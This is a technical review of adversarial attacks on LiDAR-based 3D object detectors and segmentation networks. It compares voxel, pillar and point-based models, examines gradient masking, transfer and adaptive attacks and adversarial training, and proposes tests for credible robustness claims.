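SECOND loses far more accuracy to displacements computed for PointRCNN than to those computed from its own gradient, even though PointRCNN's gradient takes no account of SECOND's grid. Much more harmful displacements therefore exist within the same budget, and following SECOND's gradient did not lead to them. A white-box attacker could also have used PointRCNN, so 70.80% cannot be SECOND's worst case. With displacements from a momentum attack on the segmentation network, SECOND's ratio falls to 41.92%, a mAP of about 29%.

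Five of the seven other detectors, including PointRCNN, produce displacements that harm SECOND more than SECOND's own do. The same is true of Voxel R-CNN and Part-A². The exceptions are other sparse voxel detectors with mean features, which share the problem. Part of PointRCNN's advantage may come from using more of the budget, since its attacked scans have a Chamfer distance of 0.0142, compared with 0.0125 for SECOND's.

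The pattern is reversed for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN, where attacks using the detector's own gradients do by far the most damage. PointPillars also uses a grid, so a grid alone does not mask the gradient. Signs of gradient masking are clearest in detectors that average their points and then apply sparse convolution. PV-RCNN, which adds keypoints with exact positions, falls in between.

Results are less consistent when attacks are transferred between datasets. Zhang and colleagues computed displacements on detectors trained on Waymo and used them against detectors trained on KITTI. Under PGD, these left Voxel R-CNN at 54.62% and Part-A² at 64.10%, well below their ratios when attacked with their own gradients. SECOND kept 84.03%, so the transferred attack was weaker than one using its own gradients. They suggest that Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² have weaknesses that attacks trained on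 unrelated data can exploit. Differences in voxel size between the Waymo and KITTI versions of a detector might also matter, because voxel size changed the direction in which SECOND's gradient worked.

The deletion results suggest that voxels don't explain every weak attack. Deleting the 2% of points selected using PDV's gradients lowers PointRCNN's ratio to 43.85%, compared with 68.49% when the points are selected using PointRCNN's own gradients. On seven of the eight detectors, including both without a grid, using another detector's gradients does more damage than using the victim's own. A more successful black-box attack therefore shows that the white-box attack is weak, but not why. For deletion, the likely reason is that the score used to rank the points is rough.

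### Does any advantage for voxels remain?

Zhang and colleagues judge that voxel-based detectors are "still generally more robust than point-based detectors". They base this on the white-box and transfer attacks together, and decline to conclude it from the white-box results alone.

The lowest ratios in the table support this judgement. They average 45.7% for the four sparse voxel detectors and 16.8% for 3DSSD and PointRCNN. Under each detector's own PGD attack, the averages were 71.9% and 16.8%, so choosing the best available attack removes about half the gap between the two groups.

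Weak attacks may also explain part of the remaining half. The lowest ratios for 3DSSD and PointRCNN come from white-box attacks with a working gradient, but for three of the four voxel detectors they come from displacements computed on another network. An attack that repaired the gradient, for example with Tao and colleagues' soft occupancy, might lower these detectors' ratios further. The 45.7% is therefore an upper limit on what they would keep against the strongest attack.

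The segmentation attack allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't use gradients from either group. The four voxel detectors average 54.3% and the two point-based ones 59.5%, so the voxel detectors' advantage disappears. PointRCNN is itself built around PointNet++, so this attack should suit it particularly well.

But the success of a transfer attack also depends on how similar the two networks are. PointPillars keeps 80.23% of its performance against the segmentation attack, the highest ratio of the eight networks, but only 7.28% against an attack that uses its own gradient. A network can therefore resist transfer attacks just because it differs from the network they were built on. The evidence favours the sparse voxel detectors over the point-based ones when each faces its worst known attack, but the size of their advantage is unknown and could be zero.

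### Defences that work until the attacker knows them

Some defences transform the scan before the detector sees it, then undo the transformation on the predicted boxes. Zhang and colleagues first tested these defences on scans prepared to attack the undefended detector. They then tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes the displacement on the transformed scan. They justify the second test by Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The results are mAP ratios in percent under PGD with a 10 cm budget.

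| Defence | PointPillars, unaware attacker | PointPillars, adaptive attack | SECOND, unaware attacker | SECOND, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.28 | 7.28 | 70.80 | 70.80 |
| Rotate by 22.5° | 59.52 | 7.66 | 75.47 | 70.56 |
| Enlarge by 2.5% | 52.13 | 7.71 | 73.97 | 68.77 |
| Mirror | 41.73 | 8.62 | 73.22 | 68.01 |
| Add noise (1 cm) | 14.08 | 6.83 | 69.42 | 65.53 |
| Round to 1 cm | 11.53 | 7.75 | 69.68 | 68.63 |

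Rotation restores much of PointPillars' accuracy when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, probably because the attack depends on where each point lies within its pillar. Enlarging the scan by 2.5% moves a point that is 20 m from the sensor by 50 cm, about three pillar widths, so its offset from the nearest pillar centre has little to do with the one the attacker used. Rounding and slight noise leave most points in the same pillar and help much less.

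The adaptive attack removes almost all of this protection. A fixed rotation only gives the attacker a different scan to start from, and the network is as vulnerable on that scan as on the original.

Noise is harder to anticipate because it changes from run to run, so the adaptive attacker averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the scan, a method called expectation over transformation. With the noise defence in place, this attack lowers SECOND's ratio to 65.53%, compared with 70.80% under the standard attack without any defence. PDV's ratio also falls, from 61.61% to 58.17%, while those for Voxel R-CNN and Part-A² change by less than a point.

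A possible reason is that averaging over noise smooths the jumps at voxel boundaries, as random trials do, and so gives a slightly better gradient. Noise alone may also reduce accuracy somewhat. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence is single results that differ by only a few points.

### What does a score above clean accuracy mean?

Adversarial training means training the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. For the attack that moves points, Zhang and colleagues generated the training scans with a 5 cm budget and a single gradient step to save time. They then tested the retrained detectors using PGD with a 10 cm budget. The table gives mAP in percent, not ratios.

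| Detector | Normal training, clean | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.64 | 49.30 | 65.62 | 84.99 |
| PDV | 75.91 | 46.77 | 71.65 | 87.61 |
| Part-A² | 74.85 | 56.22 | 72.68 | 83.29 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 74.36 | 59.67 | 73.19 | 69.71 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.03 | 35.37 | 73.31 | 60.53 |
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 4.90 | 64.69 | 47.16 |
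| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 10.49 | 70.94 | 38.36 |
| 3DSSD | 71.48 | 13.63 | 69.90 | 34.67 |

The retrained SECOND scores 84.99% mAP on attacked scans but 65.62% on clean ones, and PDV and Part-A² also score higher under attack. An attacker can stay within any budget by leaving the scan unchanged, so SECOND's mAP against the best possible attack can't exceed 65.62%. Zhang and colleagues present its rise from 49.3% to 84.99% as a remarkable gain in robustness, but an attack that leaves mAP at 84.99% is less effective than leaving the scan unchanged.

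We can only infer why detection improves so much. One possible explanation is label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio discovered in image classifiers (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). A one-step attack uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image. A classifier trained on such images can learn to infer the label from that change, and it then scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack on SECOND computes the displacement from the true boxes, so the moved points could similarly reveal where the objects are.

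Other work on image models found the same effect. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that models given one-step training were more accurate under one-step attack than on clean images, and that a random starting displacement during training helped prevent this. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, attributes most of the robustness gained from one-step training to gradient masking. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, one-step training raised accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9% under a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels, but an iterative attack with the same per-pixel limit reduced the retrained model's accuracy to 1.5%.

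However, Kurakin and colleagues also found that label leaking disappears when the test uses an iterative attack, and Zhang and colleagues tested with 40 steps. Label leaking could therefore explain SECOND's score only if those 40 steps produced a pattern much like that of one step. This is plausible for a voxel detector, since 40 steps with momentum did little more damage to SECOND than one step. The explanation would also fit the results for the other detectors, since repeated steps do more damage to most of them and none scores above its clean value.

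Another possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues reversed the attack direction against voxel-based detectors. If retraining gives SECOND a gradient with the correct sign, the reversed attack will move points in the direction that improves detection. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes a related effect in image models, where moving along the attack direction can lower the loss after one-step training. It also reports label leaking in attacks that did not use the true labels, so computing the attack from the detector's own predictions instead of the true boxes would not rule out the effect.

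Attacking the retrained SECOND in both directions would distinguish between these explanations. If the forward attack brings its mAP well below 65.62%, the high score came from the choice of direction. If both directions leave it above that value, label leaking becomes more likely. Displacements computed on PointRCNN would be a further check because they don't depend on SECOND's gradient.

The results for deletion are more believable. Training on scans with deleted points raised SECOND's mAP under the deletion attack from 47.30% to 56.80%, and PDV's from 36.54% to 58.14%, though both detectors stayed well below their clean mAP. The gains were small for PointPillars and PV-RCNN, and 3DSSD became slightly worse. Training on added points sharply reduced the clean mAP of the two point-based detectors, from over 70% to about 36%.

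Zhang and colleagues also propose balanced adversarial focal training, which gives more weight to whichever version of a scan, clean or attacked, currently has the higher loss. If the loss is 2 on the clean version and 1 on the attacked one, the clean version gets about 70% of the weight. This removed most of the drop in clean accuracy. SECOND reached 70.35% on clean scans, slightly more than with normal training, and Voxel R-CNN rose from 74.36% to 76.61%.

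All four sparse voxel detectors still score higher on attacked scans than on clean ones after this training, so their robustness remains in doubt. PDV gives a more credible result when trained on the plain sum of the two losses, scoring 73.59% on clean scans and 72.48% on attacked ones. After this training with deleted points, SECOND also gains about 3% on scans with missing laser beams. Neither that gain nor the improvement on clean scans depends on the quality of the attack.

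### A study that reverses the ranking

Chandorkar and colleagues (July 2026) reach the opposite conclusion about pillars and voxels. One version of their main white-box attack moves points instead of adding or deleting them, and a second attack also moves points. The table gives the drop in average precision as a percentage of the clean value, so higher numbers mean more damage. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D use voxels, and the other two use pillars.

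| Detector | Main attack, nuScenes, vulnerable road users | Second attack, nuScenes, vulnerable road users | Main attack, Waymo, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 85.8 | 41.9 | 91.0 |
| FocalFormer3D | 81.5 | 30.1 | 88.5 |
| PillarNeSt | 38.9 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| PointPillars | 23.9 | 26.1 | 9.4 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that high-capacity voxel detectors rely too much on fine local detail, and that merging all heights into one pillar makes the pillar detectors somewhat more stable. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grid, because the voxel and pillar detectors also have different backbones. FocalFormer3D also has a transformer that, they say, can spread disturbances from distant points to real objects. The prediction head is less likely to explain the gap between CenterPoint and PillarNeSt, since both use the same kind.

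The choice of models can't explain the contradiction with Zhang and colleagues, because both studies tested PointPillars. On Waymo, it lost 95% of its mAP in the earlier study and 9.4% of its average precision for cars in the later one. SECOND lost 28% in the earlier study, while CenterPoint, which uses a similar sparse voxel backbone, lost 91% in the later one. One study averages over classes and the other reports cars separately, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

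The attacks are the more likely cause, since Chandorkar and colleagues chose theirs specifically for LiDAR detectors. Their main attack did more damage to sparse voxel detectors, as we would expect if it avoids some of the naive gradient's failures. If it does, this would support the view that the earlier ratios for those detectors reflected weak attacks.

A better gradient for voxels would not explain why PointPillars withstands the later attack. Zhang and colleagues found displacements of up to 10 cm that almost eliminate its detections, and the later attack evidently did not find equivalent ones. The later attack's budget or loss function may be less suited to exploiting the local offsets that make PointPillars vulnerable. Running both attacks on the same trained detectors, with equal budgets and the same treatment of re-voxelisation, would settle this.

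The two studies' rankings conflict, but their successful attacks do not. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack defeats a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. By that standard, the earlier study shows that PointPillars is vulnerable, and the later one shows that CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D are too. The cases in which a detector survived are much weaker evidence of its robustness, so neither ranking is reliable.

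The pillar detectors also look weaker when attack success is counted per object instead of by average precision. Chandorkar and colleagues report that the main attack succeeds on an average of 70.2% of objects across their four detectors. If all four count equally, the attack must succeed on an average of at least 40% of objects for the two pillar detectors, even if it succeeds on every object for both voxel detectors.

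The studies also disagree about point density. Zhang and colleagues infer that denser scans make detectors more robust. PDV, for example, kept 84.37% of its mAP on Waymo but 61.61% on KITTI. In the later study, the main attack reduced FocalFormer3D's average precision for cars by 38.9% on nuScenes, which has a sparser sensor, and by 88.5% on Waymo. The two pillar detectors' losses hardly differed between the datasets. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that dense scans give an attacker more detail to manipulate. The effect of density seems to depend on the attack and the detector, so dense scans are not a general defence.

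Chandorkar and colleagues found that all four detectors resist black-box attacks, but their evidence comes only from LiDAttack. A month later, *CMS-Attack* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a black-box attack on detectors that combine LiDAR and camera data. By the paper's measure, the attack succeeded in 59% of cases within ten queries when the attacker saw only the detector's decisions, and in every case when the attacker had partial access to the system. Adding fabricated points did far more damage than deleting points. Because these are different detectors, the results weaken Chandorkar and colleagues' finding but don't refute it.

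### Do segmentation networks show the same signs?

Segmentation has received less attention. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2023) called its robustness relatively unexplored at the time. The study developed three attacks that change the points themselves and compared several networks on SemanticKITTI, including Cylinder3D. A ranking of detectors from an attack experiment may not hold for segmentation, which uses different networks and a different measure of success.

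In Tao and colleagues' experiments, Cylinder3D on SemanticKITTI shows no clear signs of gradient masking. The naive attack is nearly as strong as the one with the repaired gradient and becomes stronger with every increase in budget, so Cylinder3D's low scores under attack are evidence of real weakness. MinkowskiNet on ScanNet does show clear signs of masking, since repairing the gradient made the attack far stronger at the same budget. Its higher scores under the naive attack are therefore not evidence of robustness.

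### Tests for a credible claim of robustness

The warning signs and the failures above suggest a set of tests for any voxel-based network that someone presents as robust:

1. **Check the gradient on the network as deployed.** The evaluator should re-voxelise after every step and compare the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts.
2. **Run a random control.** It should move points as far as the attack does. Zhang and colleagues' jitter test comes close, since noise with a standard deviation of 6 cm per axis moves a point by 9.6 cm on average, but they used it to compare training methods.
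3. **Repair the gradient.** Soft occupancy or averaging over noise can account for voxel changes. The evaluator should try both directions on each trained version of the network, including after adversarial training.
4. **Borrow attacks.** At a minimum, these should come from a point-based detector, a segmentation network and a version of the victim with larger voxels.
5. **Raise the budget until detection fails.** If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack needs improvement before its results at realistic budgets mean anything.
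6. **Tell the attacker about the defence.** This includes any transformation of the input, and the distribution of any random noise.
7. **Combine the attacks object by object.** An object should count as safe only if the detector finds it under every attack. If one attack hides 30% of the cars and another hides a different 30%, each leaves 70% detected, but only 40% survive both.

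## How do these attacks differ from attacks on image models?

An image reaches a network as a grid of brightness values. An attack changes the values but leaves the grid in place, so each pixel keeps the same neighbours and takes part in the same convolutions. An attack on a point cloud moves the points, and their positions determine which voxels exist, what they contain and where a sparse network computes. Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast between image and point attacks.

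The difference comes from how the network stores the scan, not from the LiDAR sensor. Some segmentation networks store it as a range image, with one row per laser beam and one column per horizontal direction. Moving a point along its ray changes the distance stored in its cell, but not which cell it is in. Gkillas and colleagues attack three such networks by applying ordinary PGD to the stored values. No value can change cell during the attack, so it avoids the jumps between voxels that a naive gradient doesn't capture. On SemanticKITTI, their strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the mIoU of one of the networks, LENet, from 64.7% to 34.7%.

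### Budgets, distances and input size

The usual budget for images is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range from black to white. Pixels stay in place however large the budget is. A budget that lets points move 5 cm is only 0.07% of the 70 m depth of a driving scene. The same fraction as in images would be 2.2 m, enough to destroy the shape of a car. But 5 cm is also the full width of a voxel in SECOND, so moving a lone point that far along a horizontal axis empties its voxel.

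Studies of single objects use a different scale. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits each object into a unit cube and allows every coordinate to change by up to 0.16, which would be 72 cm for a 4.5 m car that filled the cube. Its attacks move points much less than this limit allows. Against PointNet, the overall $\ell_2$ norm of the changes is 0.163 for 1,024 points, a typical displacement of 0.005 per point, or about 2 cm on the same car.

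Distance is also harder to define between point clouds than between images. Two versions of an image have matching pixels, so researchers can subtract one from the other. The points in two clouds may not match up this way, so researchers use the Chamfer distance, which averages the distances from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud, or the Hausdorff distance, which takes the largest of them.

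Suppose 100 points lie in a row, 1 cm apart, and an attack shifts them all by 1 cm along the row. Every point moves, and if the voxels are 2 cm wide, half of the points change voxel. But 99 of the new positions coincide with old ones, so the Chamfer distance (the sum of the averages in both directions) is only 0.02 cm, while the Hausdorff distance is 1 cm. The contents of the voxels also hardly change, as long as the features depend only on position. By contrast, shifting a detailed image by one pixel can greatly change the brightness of many pixels.

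Which of two attacks rates as less visible can depend on the measure. In Chen, Li and colleagues' comparison on ModelNet40, with DGCNN as the victim network, the attack GeoA³ has a smaller Hausdorff distance than SI-Adv (0.006 versus 0.020) but a larger $\ell_2$ norm (2.2 versus 1.1).

Input size explains little of the difference between attacks on images and attacks on point clouds, because the two kinds of input are comparable in size and back-propagation handles both. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, the same as the number of coordinates in a cloud of 1,024 points. A driving scan of 100,000 points has 300,000 coordinates, about twice the number of values in a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

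### Is there a standard test for 3D detection?

Image researchers have had a standard test of robustness since 2020, when Croce and Hein published AutoAttack. It runs a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network. The attacks adjust their own settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if none of them makes the network misclassify it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by this kind of test.

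No equivalent for 3D detection seems to exist as of October 2026. According to Gkillas and colleagues, the general attack libraries ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and secml do not natively support LiDAR scans or 3D outputs. Their toolkit, LiDAR-SHIELD, comes closest to a shared tool, because any detector can connect to it. But it runs ordinary PGD with user-chosen settings, and it has no leaderboard.

The toolkit also uses whatever gradient the detector's code produces. If voxelisation has degraded that gradient, the attack will be weak, and others who use the toolkit with that detector will get the same weak result. The design makes this easy to fix, since an evaluator could add soft occupancy to the detector without changing the toolkit.

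Gkillas and colleagues' segmentation results show why it matters to test with varied attacks. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, PGD leaves LENet at 38.3% mIoU, while Square Attack, which uses no gradient, leaves it at 19.5%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a warning sign that the white-box attack is not working well. Voxelisation cannot be the cause here, because no voxels are involved, but PGD's step size may be. PGD takes 40 steps, each 1/40 of the budget, so under the $\ell_\infty$ norm a value reaches its limit only if all 40 steps go in the same direction. AutoAttack guards against badly chosen step sizes by adapting them, and against unhelpful gradients by including Square Attack.

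The lack of a standard also makes results hard to compare. In Gkillas and colleagues' test, the black-box attack LiDAttack lowered SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.43% to 52.51%, a relative drop of about 25%. Chandorkar and colleagues found drops of no more than 2.6% on nuScenes with the same attack. The detectors, datasets and settings all differ, so it is unclear which accounts for the gap. Chandorkar and colleagues followed one of the principles behind AutoAttack by choosing attacks so that each detector would face at least one suited to its design. However, they report results for each attack separately and don't give the share of objects that survive all of them.

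*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) is a large benchmark for a different threat, a roadside device that adds false laser returns or suppresses real ones. It simulates these attacks in twelve altered versions of the Waymo validation data, with more than 460,000 scans in total, and tests nine detectors. Injection adds between 100 and 1,000 points in the shape of a recorded vehicle, and removal deletes 90 to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60° wide. Detectors that do better on clean data tend to resist removal better and injection worse. *ATLAS* traces the weakness to injection to a common training method that pastes recorded objects into other scans.

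*ATLAS* uses no gradients, so a detector can't score well on it just because its gradients are useless. The attacks also don't adapt to the detector, so a good score doesn't show how the detector would fare against an attacker who searches for its weak points.

### Third dimension or input-dependent computation?

Gradient attacks work well against 3D networks that read points directly, so the third dimension itself does not explain the difficulty of attacking voxel-based networks. Chen, Li and colleagues attacked PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and CurveNet, and the better of their two methods, SubAttack, succeeded on at least 99.8% of ModelNet40 objects for each network. Several older gradient attacks in their comparison reached 100%.

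Tao and colleagues tested the other possible cause by attacking image networks whose computation depends on the input. SkipNet has small gates that decide for each image which layers to run. DynConv predicts a mask for each image and runs its convolutions only at the pixels inside the mask. For a layer $H$ with input features $F$ and gate $o$, which is 1 or 0, SkipNet's output is

$$F' = o\,H(F) + (1-o)\,F .$$

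When the gate $o$ switches, the output jumps by the difference between $H(F)$ and $F$. The naive attack treats $o$ as a constant. LGM replaces the hard gate with a sigmoid, as in soft occupancy, and adds the term $\frac{\partial o}{\partial X}\,(H(F)-F)$ to the gradient, where $X$ is the image.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, after a single gradient step. The budget is in brightness steps out of 255. Both adaptive networks build on ResNet-101, an ordinary network that runs the same layers for every image. All three networks are about 77% accurate on clean images.

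| Budget | DynConv, naive | DynConv, LGM | SkipNet, naive | SkipNet, LGM | ResNet-101, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.69 | 11.31 | 10.14 | 10.09 | 9.29 |
| 2 | 10.20 | 7.84 | 9.45 | 6.82 | 8.39 |
| 4 | 11.60 | 4.52 | 11.61 | 5.35 | 10.14 |
| 8 | 14.37 | 3.36 | 15.33 | 5.25 | 12.89 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 2.54 | 12.28 | 4.28 | 9.67 |

LGM and the naive attack perform almost equally at the smallest budget, but LGM's advantage grows as the step gets longer. A lagged gradient would produce this pattern, because longer steps switch more of the network. The share of DynConv's pixel positions that switch under the naive attack rises from 2.65% at a budget of 1 to 9.71% at 16.

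But ResNet-101 has no switches, and the naive attack on it also becomes less effective as the budget rises from 2 to 8. A long step can overshoot in any network. LGM also brings the adaptive networks far below ResNet-101, so it probably does more than account for the switches.

The sigmoid's steepness $\lambda$ may explain some of this. Tao and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 40 on images and found that small ones worked best for long steps. At 0.0001, the sigmoid is almost flat, so every gate is about half open and the added term nearly vanishes. The attack then mostly follows the gradient of a network that partly runs every layer, which may be a better direction for a long step. Attacking that half-open network without the added term would separate the effect of the half-open gates from that of the term.

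Taking more steps removes most of LGM's advantage. On CIFAR-10, DynConv's accuracy after one step with a budget of 8 is 14.08% under the naive attack and 5.05% under LGM. With 100 steps, both attacks succeed on every image. So that the two attacks could still differ, Tao and colleagues then allowed the attack to change only 5% of the pixels. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Attack, 100 steps | DynConv, naive | DynConv, LGM | SkipNet, naive | SkipNet, LGM |
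|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 46.27 | 46.93 | 52.62 | 53.46 |
| PGD | 44.92 | 45.95 | 51.20 | 52.21 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 46.76 | 47.00 | 53.60 | 53.68 |
| AutoAttack | 47.29 | 47.85 | 54.02 | 54.62 |

LGM adds at most about one percentage point, while replacing PGD with AutoAttack adds more than two, so the choice of attack matters more here than the repaired gradient. Tao and colleagues found that LGM's lead was clearest early in the attack. On ScanNet, however, the naive attack and LGM still differ by 45 points of mIoU after 50 steps with a 1 cm budget.

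The limit on pixels makes the image result less decisive than it looks. When the attack can change only 5% of the pixels, about 1% of DynConv's positions switch, compared with about 5% when it can change the whole image. The near-tie therefore comes from a setting where the network's structure hardly changes, and in the whole-image setting both attacks already reach 100%.

Even so, more steps should help in images, because pixel values still affect the loss through the rest of the network after a gate switches, and the next gradient takes the switch into account. On ScanNet, a coordinate affects the loss only through the choice of voxel. On SemanticKITTI, it also affects the loss through the point features, and there the naive attack and LGM nearly tie. DGCNN also supports this explanation, since its gradient remains useful to attackers even though it rebuilds its graph of neighbouring points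 as the input changes.

Three-dimensional input alone is therefore not enough to defeat a gradient attack, and neither is input-dependent computation alone. Gradient attacks seem to become less effective when the computation depends on the input and the attacked values have no other strong effect on the loss. SECOND fits this description because the coordinates it receives are only voxel means, which barely affect its output.

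### Rounded brightness and JPEG compression

Attacks on image models involve rounding too, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding changes a value by at most 0.5, while the attack itself is usually allowed to change it by up to 8.

Coarser rounding can serve as a defence. Zhang and colleagues mention two examples from the image literature: reducing the number of brightness levels and applying JPEG compression before classification. With eight levels, each covers 32 of the original brightness values. If a pixel is equally likely to lie anywhere within its level, raising it by 8 has a 25% chance of pushing it into the next level, which raises the stored value by 32. The average change is therefore still 8.

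Rounding values in an image has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, as voxelisation does. But each rounded value jumps in the same direction as the attacker's change and, on average, by the right amount, so an attacker can treat the rounding as the identity on the backward pass. This doesn't work for voxels, because voxel means jump in the opposite direction to a point's movement when it crosses a boundary, and a voxel's index only identifies the voxel.

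JPEG resembles voxelisation more closely because it works on small cells. It divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of 64 wave patterns of different frequencies, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. At a medium quality setting, the steps for brightness range from 10 to 121. Changing one pixel's brightness by 8 changes each pattern's strength by at most 2, so rounding usually removes the change. Raising all 64 pixels by 8 raises the block's average term by 64, which is four steps of 16, so the change survives rounding. Averaging point features within a voxel similarly cancels scattered movements but keeps coordinated ones.

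The analogy between voxelisation and JPEG compression fails at the edges of the cells, where a small movement can put a point in a different voxel and leave the old one empty. A pixel stays in the same JPEG block whatever its brightness, no block ever disappears, and the decompressed image is close to the original. Athalye and colleagues could therefore bypass both JPEG and reduced brightness levels by using BPDA with the identity function. The 3D counterpart of these defences is rounding the coordinates to the nearest centimetre. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found that it gave no protection once the attacker knew about it.

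### How much of the gap comes from weak attacks?

At face value, voxel networks look far more robust than image networks. A 100-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 fools undefended classifiers on every CIFAR-10 image, while the voxel-based detector SECOND keeps 70.80% of its mAP when an attack uses its gradient to move points by up to 10 cm.

Some of this difference comes from how each field counts success. An image classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack succeeds if that answer is wrong. A detector gives an answer for each object, so an attack that hides three of the ten cars in every scan damages every output, but the detector still finds 70% of the cars.

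Weak attacks explain another part of the difference. When the attack uses a repaired gradient and a 5 cm budget, MinkowskiNet on ScanNet fails almost as completely as image models do. Displacements taken from another network lower SECOND's ratio by a further 29 points. PointPillars' performance collapses even when the attack uses the naive gradient.

SECOND's remaining score may be due to the model itself. Averaging the points in a voxel cancels opposite movements, and points displaced by 10 cm still outline a car several metres long. The second reason is weak on its own, because image classifiers fail on images changed by 8/255 even though a person can still recognise them perfectly.

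With a budget equal to the voxel size, LGM still leaves MinkowskiNet classifying 55.15% of ModelNet40 objects correctly, even though it repairs the gradient. SubAttack fools point-based classifiers on the same objects almost every time. But the two studies use different budgets and attack algorithms, so the voxel network's higher accuracy could come from a tighter limit on the attacker.
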